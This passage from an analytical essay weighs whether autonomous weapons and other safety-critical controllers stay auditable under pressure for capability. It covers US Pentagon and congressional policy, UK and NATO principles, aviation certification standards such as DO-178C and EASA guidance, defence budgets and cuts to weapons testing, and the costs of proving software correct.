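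Explainability is not among these qualities. A guarded network could have all four even if nobody understood its decisions, because engineers could steer it through training, watch what it does and switch it off. The memorandum neither orders the department to remove the clause on explainable technology nor gives a reason to keep it. It does call for rigorous testing, evaluation, validation and verification, and holds commanders accountable for protecting civil liberties.

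A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, warned Hegseth in a letter that a hurried update could weaken safeguards and lead to the deaths of US troops, allies or civilians (Gallego, 2026). He added that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident to get the host country to restrict US bases or flights. Gallego asked six questions about issues such as friendly fire, manipulation by adversaries and civilian harm, but he did not ask whether anyone must be able to explain the weapons' decisions. Horowitz was less worried about the rewrite and told NOTUS that the military would want reliable weapons anyway, although he thought Congress should pass a law to protect the role of human judgement.

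The update was due on 3 September. As of early December 2026, the January 2023 directive, including its clause on explainable technology, appears to be the latest public version. Its definitions could matter as much as that clause, because they determine which weapons go to senior review. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for updating the definitions rather than starting again.

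The department has moved ahead with its plans for using such weapons. In late November, officials set a target of 1 October 2027 for a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The command would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters.

### Records of target selection

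The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a stricter framework in June as part of the annual defence bill. It would write the directive's review process into law and require autonomous weapons to have human supervision, a way to stop an engagement and fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. It would also set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes Senator Mark Kelly's provision to keep humans in authority over lethal force.

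The most important provision for auditors would require weapons to record "target selection data and logic", in Liang's summary. Such records need little storage. Ten bits can identify which leaf of a 1,024-leaf decision tree was used, so five minutes of decisions at 50 per second would take up about 19 kilobytes, plus the inputs. The parameters of the car-following network described earlier would fit in about 51 kilobytes, and the weapon would need to store them only once per version.

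An investigator can use the leaf number to find the short list of tests behind a decision tree's choice. With a copy of a neural network, the investigator can repeat the decision, but only if the record also includes the type of processor, because tiny rounding differences changed the outcome of some simulated dogfights. Whether the network's weights count as a record of "logic" is open to argument. If they do, the provision requires good records but not a readable controller. Otherwise, manufacturers would have to add an explanation that may misrepresent the network, or select targets in some other way.

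The Pentagon's operational test office would have to check that the weapons work as expected, although this year's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The House version would require the Pentagon to update its policy on autonomous systems and consider many of the same issues, but it would leave more of the details to the department.

The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that Democrats in both chambers opposed the legislation because of the war in Iran, so the votes are weak evidence of support for or opposition to the provisions on autonomy. The Senate's bill failed to reach the floor in a vote of 50 to 46. On 18 September, POGO, a watchdog group, expected the two chambers to begin negotiating a final text, possibly using the committee's version as the Senate's text. The bill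 does not appear to have become law by early December, and negotiators could still drop the requirement for records.

### British and NATO policy

The UK Ministry of Defence published its rules for AI, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. They implement five ethical principles it published in 2022. One of these, "Understanding", requires relevant individuals to have an appropriate understanding of AI systems and their outputs, and requires the design to explicitly include the means of achieving it.

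The British principle is stronger than the US clause in that it covers a system's outputs as well as its technology, so a British auditor has a better case for asking why a controller chose a particular action. But the ministry also accepts in its 2022 policy that some machine-learning systems are hard to explain fully. For these, it requires that people can audit either the system or its outputs well enough to satisfy those accountable for the system. A neural network with thorough tests and records could qualify.

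NATO adopted six principles for military AI in 2021. One of them, "Explainability and Traceability", requires AI applications to be "appropriately understandable and transparent" and mentions review methods and validation by NATO or its members. It does not specify who must understand the application, or how well. All three policies depend on some form of the word "appropriate", so two officials could apply the same text to the same network and reach opposite decisions.

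### Why aviation software traces every requirement

Civil aviation rules are much more specific. For large airliners, a failure that would cause a catastrophe should occur less often than about once per billion flight hours. To demonstrate this with 95% confidence by testing alone, engineers would need about three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Regulators therefore also examine how engineers develop the software.

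The usual standard is DO-178C, which the US body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE published in 2011. The more dangerous a failure would be, the more objectives the software must meet, from 26 at level D to 71 at level A. Engineers must trace every requirement to the code that implements it, and all code back to a requirement.

In the braking program, for example, the main requirement is to stop 2 m short of the obstacle, and a more detailed requirement is to brake fully if the gap is 2 m or less. One line of code implements the detailed requirement, and a test at a gap of 1.9 m checks it. If a line implements no requirement, engineers must explain or remove it. This process would probably have caught the unreachable branch in the metal-rolling program.

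Engineers also measure how much of the code their tests exercise. At level A, they must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the rule "brake if the obstacle is near and either the car is fast or the road is wet", four tests are enough:

| Near | Fast | Wet | Brake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

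The first two tests differ only in "near", the first and third only in "fast", and the last two only in "wet".

These methods reveal little about a neural network. The code that runs a ReLU network can be a short loop that computes one unit after another. A single test can execute every line of this loop and produce both outcomes of the comparison with zero. That test covers all of the code but almost none of the network's behaviour, which depends on the weights. DO-178C allows engineers to treat the weights as a separate data file. They would still need requirements for its contents, and no requirement for a braking system implies that a particular weight should be 0.37 rather than 0.41.

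DO-333, the formal methods supplement published with DO-178C, allows a proof to replace some tests. A proof that a network always brakes hard enough would be valuable evidence that it meets the requirement to stop in time, but it would not supply the missing links between requirements and individual weights.

### A separate route for machine learning

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposes to trace requirements to data and measured behaviour instead. Its guidance, a concept paper last expanded in March 2024, describes a process called learning assurance. Engineers first define the conditions in which the system will operate. They then show that their training and test data represent those conditions, that the trained model meets its requirements on data not used in training, and that the version installed in the aircraft behaves like the one they tested.

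For the braking task, engineers could divide the gap into 5 m slices and the speed into 1 m/s slices, then collect data for each of the 600 combinations. Twelve inputs with ten slices each would give a trillion combinations, so engineers would have to argue that a much smaller sample is representative, and a reviewer would have to judge that argument. This is a weaker link than the one between a requirement and a line of code.

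EASA also treats explanation separately and distinguishes between its audiences. Pilots need explanations they can use during flight, while engineers and accident investigators need enough information to analyse the system before and after use. Where learning assurance or explanation leaves gaps, the guidance allows other safeguards, such as a monitor with a conventional backup. Engineers could develop the monitor and backup under DO-178C and keep the network outside the most critical part of the design.

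The 2024 guidance is not binding and covers systems that assist people or work with them, but not fully autonomous ones. It covers only supervised and unsupervised learning, in which a model learns from a collected set of data. This excludes reinforcement learning, which produced most of the neural controllers in racing and air combat. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on NPA 2025-07, its first formal regulatory proposal for trustworthy AI in aviation, and planned a second proposal to apply the first to particular areas of aviation.

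Manufacturers and regulators are also writing an industry standard through SAE International (as ARP6983) and EUROCAE (as ED-324). It would add a development process for the machine-learning part of a system and leave the surrounding software and hardware to existing standards. The first edition concentrates on models that are trained before installation and do not change in flight. The standard was still a draft in 2025, and regulators would have to recognise a published edition before applicants could rely on it as an accepted way to show compliance. Without an accepted method, an applicant has to agree on one with the regulator for each project.

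A distilled decision tree does not fit neatly into either route. It runs as ordinary if-then code, so tests can cover every branch, but its thresholds come from a teacher's decisions rather than written requirements. Engineers could write and justify a requirement for each leaf of a ten-leaf tree. With 1,024 leaves, they would probably write requirements to match what the tree already does. Every leaf would then trace to a requirement, but this would give no one a reason to trust the thresholds.

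## Whether pressure for capability drives out auditable designs

If readable controllers lose to opaque ones, people who need to win may stop using them, whatever the rules require. On this view auditable designs are unsustainable, because they last only until a rival fields something better. The argument has four premises:

1. Opaque controllers perform better than auditable ones.
2. The difference is large enough to decide contests.
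3. Designers of auditable controllers cannot close the gap.
4. Armed forces, companies and regulators will relax their rules sooner than lose.

The argument depends on all four premises. Someone who gave each an 80% chance of being true, and treated them as independent, would give all four together about a 41% chance. Auditable designs could also disappear simply because training a network may cost less than writing and checking rules.

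### A version that could turn out false

To test the claim that pressure for capability drives out auditable designs, an analyst could count the new machines entering service each year whose controller errors could kill someone. A machine would count as auditable if its maker could prove a stated safety property of the closed loop, or if a trained outsider could predict its decisions for 95% of new inputs. The claim would be true if fewer than 10% of these new machines were auditable by 2036, and false if more than a third were. These thresholds are arbitrary, but fixing them now would stop either side from moving them later.

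The share of new machines that pass can fall even if nobody replaces an auditable controller with an opaque one. If 60 of 100 new machines pass this year and 60 of 400 pass in ten years, the share falls from 60% to 15%. The analyst should therefore also record replacements, such as Tesla's switch from hand-written driving code to a neural network.

Such a count would be hard to make for weapons. Tan points out that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, so analysts would disagree about which systems to count. Public evidence is also shrinking. In a letter released by Senator Warren's office (2026), members of Congress complained that all the unclassified annual reports of the Pentagon's operational test office had disappeared from its website by 31 July.

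### How much the controller matters in a contest

Results from drone racing and simulated dogfights support the first premise for fast contests, but the large gap in training leaves open whether readable controllers could catch up.

In Ukraine, the people and software supporting a drone often seem to matter more than how well it flies itself. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides. Yet a single small attack drone typically needs a team of three to six people, including a pilot and a commander who approves the attack. CSIS attributes much of Ukraine's strength to Delta, software that combines reports from many sensors and tracks whose drone is where.

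A side can also make up for a weaker controller by using more drones. If one side's drones hit their targets 60% of the time and the other's 50%, the second side needs 120 drones to match the first side's 100. In October 2025, Russia attacked Ukrainian cities with about 5,300 Shahed-type drones and 222 missiles. Neither side can add aircraft in a one-against-one dogfight, so the premise is more plausible there.

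Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has drawn a similar lesson from Ukraine. In a speech reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), he called for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt" rather than one winning type of drone. Fast adaptation does not clearly favour opaque controllers. Engineers can correct some fuzzy trees by changing one rule, and they can retrain a guarded network without repeating the guard's proof. But the need for speed counts against any design, readable or not, that requires months of approval after each change.

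Jamming creates a stronger demand for neural networks. Most drones depend on a radio link to an operator, and an enemy who jams the link can make them useless. A drone that has to finish its attack alone must recognise the target in camera images, which in practice requires a neural network. Steering towards a target it has already recognised does not. The pressure to use neural networks is therefore greatest in vision, where readable alternatives are weakest.

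### What the US budget shows

The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) gives the research and testing budget for 2026 and the request for 2027. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group develops and buys drones for all the services. Live-fire testing measures how well equipment survives attacks and how much damage weapons do.

| Budget line | 2026 | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | $226 million | $54.6 billion |
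| Operational test office | $336 million | $112 million |
| Live-fire testing (part of the test office) | $108 million | $11 million |

The request for the autonomous warfare group was about 240 times its 2026 budget, but 98% of the request was one-time money outside the annual spending bills. The administration hoped to get this money through reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority in each chamber. By August, three of the four defence committees had produced their bills, none of which provided for the one-time money, according to Defense One's *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* (2026). The House Appropriations Committee gave the group $1 billion.

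The rest became less likely after the November elections. McDougall (2026), in *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown*, thought a reconciliation bill was probably no longer an option. Senator Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, said Congress was "out of time" for one (Beinart, 2026, *Coons*). The group could still get more than $1 billion, because the Senate's bill moves nearly $69 billion of the requested one-time money into the annual budget and lists drones among its priorities (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Defense, 2027*). Even $1 billion would be more than four times the group's 2026 funding.

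This is good evidence of pressure to field more autonomous weapons quickly, but weak evidence about opaque controllers, because the same money could buy drones controlled by rules, by neural networks or by a pilot over a radio link.

The deadlines for the new Autonomous Warfare Command also show the hurry. Vincent reports that a memo of 30 November calls for officials to discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of December and nominate its commander by 7 January 2027. The memo adds that the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, so officials evidently do not plan to wait for Congress before starting work.

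### Cutting the testers

The cuts to the operational test office are better evidence that institutions will relax their rules. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink, on the grounds that it was a drag on "our ability to rapidly and effectively deploy the best systems", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that he expected to save $300 million a year. That is about 0.5% of the request for the autonomous warfare group, so speed was probably a stronger motive than money.

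Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined the results in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Its staffing figures add up to 89 civilian positions in May 2025, 30 a month later and 45 by January 2026. The number of weapon programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 within a year. Staff told GAO they had too many programmes to cover and sometimes lacked the expertise. They also feared the services could use a fast-track route for new weapons to avoid some tests. By February 2026, the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 fast-track efforts, according to the letter from Senator Warren's office.

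These cuts matter most for neural controllers. If a network has no proven properties and nobody can interpret it, most of the evidence that it is safe comes from testing. With fewer testers, an opaque controller becomes easier to deploy, and a manufacturer has less to gain from offering a proof of safety.

Congress has pushed back. Its defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to request enough money for the test office to do its job. Liang reports that the Senate committee's proposal to make autonomous weapons record their targeting logic came largely from a Democratic bill, but that the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The proposal would also ban the use of AI or autonomy in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, however well the technology performed. But the same committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI. A well-documented neural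 network might satisfy the committee's desire for both more of these weapons and better records of what they do.

### The case against waiting

CSIS argues that "Indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia learns from every engagement in Ukraine and the United States cannot keep up by deliberating. If forces learn mainly by using autonomous weapons, a force that waits for complete proofs before using them will fall further behind each month.

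That is a serious argument for starting early, but it does not show that the weapons must be opaque. Engineers who want to learn from a failed attack need to know what the drone sensed and why it acted. CSIS recommends systematic analysis after each mission and wants the United States to experiment in its own training exercises, where it can control the risks. A readable controller could speed up this learning.

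CSIS also finds that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning a drone that plans its route, finds a target and chooses how to strike it without help. It says Russia has come closest, with a drone called the V2U, but later in the same paper it describes Russia as "already fielding fully autonomous systems". The two statements are consistent only if "fully autonomous" means something less than end-to-end autonomy. The finding is a reason to doubt that opaque controllers have already taken over. It does not show that armed forces would refuse to use end-to-end autonomy, because the technology may simply not be ready.

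### What commanders want

Commanders have their own reasons to avoid weapons they cannot predict. Former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz expects the military to insist on reliable weapons whatever happens to the directive. Paul Scharre argued in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) that a flaw in an autonomous weapon can repeat across a whole fleet before anyone steps in. A thousand drones with the same software may all make a targeting mistake that a tired soldier would make once.

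The US Army kept the Patriot air-defence system after such failures. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the system had operated largely automatically and that its crews had learned to trust the software, and it recommended more human control. The 2027 budget request still included $10.9 billion for Patriot interceptors, according to Defense One. The Patriot ran on conventional code that engineers could read, but this did not prevent the accidents.

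A commander can want a reliable weapon without wanting a readable controller. A commander would probably choose a network that hits the right target 99% of the time over a set of rules that does so 95% of the time, even if nobody could explain the network's choices. Commanders' caution is therefore a stronger reason for testing and runtime guards than for readable controllers.

The risk commanders accept also depends on the stakes. Suppose an opaque controller wins, on average, 55 of every 100 engagements instead of 50, but also attacks one friendly aircraft. A force fighting for survival might accept that, while a peacetime air force would probably ground aircraft using it after the first such attack.

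The White House's June memorandum is weak evidence that this caution is fading. *Speed Over Caution* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) notes that the memorandum dropped several layers of review before deployment. But Horowitz and Jack Shanahan, founder of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, both linked the memorandum to the dispute with Anthropic in interviews for *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026). That dispute was about whether a vendor may restrict how the government uses its AI, not how predictable a weapon must be.

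### Regulators and courts

Civil aviation is the clearest case of regulation withstanding pressure for capability. Regulators have no standard method for approving a controller trained by reinforcement learning, so manufacturers cannot simply install one in a critical part of an airliner. This restriction is easier to maintain because it applies to every competitor, whereas no regulator can bind both sides in a war. An airline without a neural autopilot is at no disadvantage if its rivals cannot use one either.

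Accidents can also be expensive. In October 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors company, hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) as it pulled over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and said one reason was that the company had withheld information about the crash. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The case gives companies a strong reason to avoid accidents and be open about their records, but little reason to choose rules over networks.

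Liability is weaker for US weapons. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected military contractors from many lawsuits over design defects. The protection applies if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed any dangers known to it but not to the government. A company that cannot read its own controller may know of fewer dangers to disclose, so this rule could discourage it from looking for them.

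### Cheaper code and cheaper proofs

The premise that AI tools could change most is that auditable designs cannot catch up. Proofs about software used to take a great deal of work. The original proof of seL4, a small operating-system core later used on an experimental uncrewed helicopter, took about 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of code. That is roughly half a working day per line, so a 600-line controller would take about 300 working days.

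AI tools now write machine-checked proofs as well as code. Because a separate program checks every step, a language model can fail many times without making the final proof less reliable.

The 2026 control-software work described earlier shows part of this change. Language models wrote readable game controllers without proofs and checked networks for very small problems, and a coding agent wrote a leading network verifier. None of these projects produced both a readable controller for a real aircraft and a proof of its closed-loop behavior.

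Some costs will fall more slowly than others. Suppose an auditable controller costs $10 million more than a neural one: $4 million for code and proofs, $3 million for the specification and the physics model, and $3 million for flight tests. It also performs worse, which the buyer counts as a $5 million loss, so its total disadvantage is $15 million. If its faster approval and fewer accidents are worth $12 million to the buyer, the buyer will choose the neural controller.

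If AI tools cut the cost of code and proofs by 90%, the auditable controller's disadvantage falls to $11.4 million and the buyer switches to it. But if a better network then raises the value of the lost performance from $5 million to $6 million, the disadvantage rises to $12.4 million and the buyer switches back. The outcome depends on whether the cost of code and proofs falls faster than the value of the lost performance rises, and nobody appears to have measured both on the same task.

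The same tools can also help people who build networks by writing simulators and rewards for training, and the verifier that the coding agent wrote checks networks rather than rules. If such verifiers improve enough, more networks will be verifiable but still unreadable. These networks would count as auditable under the definition above, so easier proofs could keep auditable designs in use while reducing the need for readable ones.

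Making code easier to produce may even make controllers harder to read. The Pentagon requires a person to approve every AI-written change to safety-critical functions. If an agent produces 20 versions of a 1,000-line controller in a day and a reviewer reads 200 lines an hour, reviewing them all takes 100 hours, so a human reader could not keep up, though a proof checker could. Teams under pressure will be tempted to approve code that nobody has read closely.

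The effort needed for proofs should fall fastest for runtime guards, which are small and have short specifications. If engineers retrain a network 20 times, they can reuse the guard's proof for all 20 versions, whereas they may need to repeat a proof about the network itself each time.

### Whole, as guards or on paper

Controllers are most likely to remain fully auditable where the inputs are few and clean, a neural network would improve performance only slightly, and all competitors answer to the same regulator. Much of civil aviation fits this description. Power grid control might too, if a distilled decision tree can match a well-trained network there. Small attack drones do not fit it, because they rely on camera images and their makers compete with an enemy who follows different rules.

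In fast contests, auditable designs are more likely to survive as guards. Air forces can then use the best available network and still prove that it stays within certain limits, as the X-62A flights suggest. Such aircraft would pass by the count proposed earlier, so the claim of unsustainability would be false. But we still would not know why an aircraft chose a particular target.

Pressure for capability can also weaken guards. In the braking task, a team that wanted fewer interruptions could remove the guard's allowance for a 0.2-second brake delay, which would let a vehicle travelling at 30 m/s come 6 m closer before the guard steps in. The guard would still run and produce records, but the proof would no longer hold. An auditor should therefore track every change to a guard's limits and how often the guard steps in.

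A system can have complete safety documents and still not be auditable, if nobody can use them to check the machine. This happened with a simple controller on the Boeing 737 MAX. Its MCAS software followed a short rule that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. Boeing was competing with a new Airbus model and wanted to spare airlines expensive pilot training. According to a 2019 *Seattle Times* investigation, Boeing's safety analysis told the regulator that MCAS could move the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time, but the final version could move it by 2.5. Two aircraft crashed after faulty sensor readings set off MCAS, killing 346 people.

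Pressure weakened the checking of MCAS, but anyone with the right documents could still have understood the design. The Pentagon risks the same result if it keeps its clause on explainable technology while cutting the staff who test weapons. An outsider could look for weakened checking by choosing a recorded decision at random and asking the manufacturer to reproduce it from the approved software and the saved inputs. If the manufacturer cannot, the audit file does not describe the machine in service.
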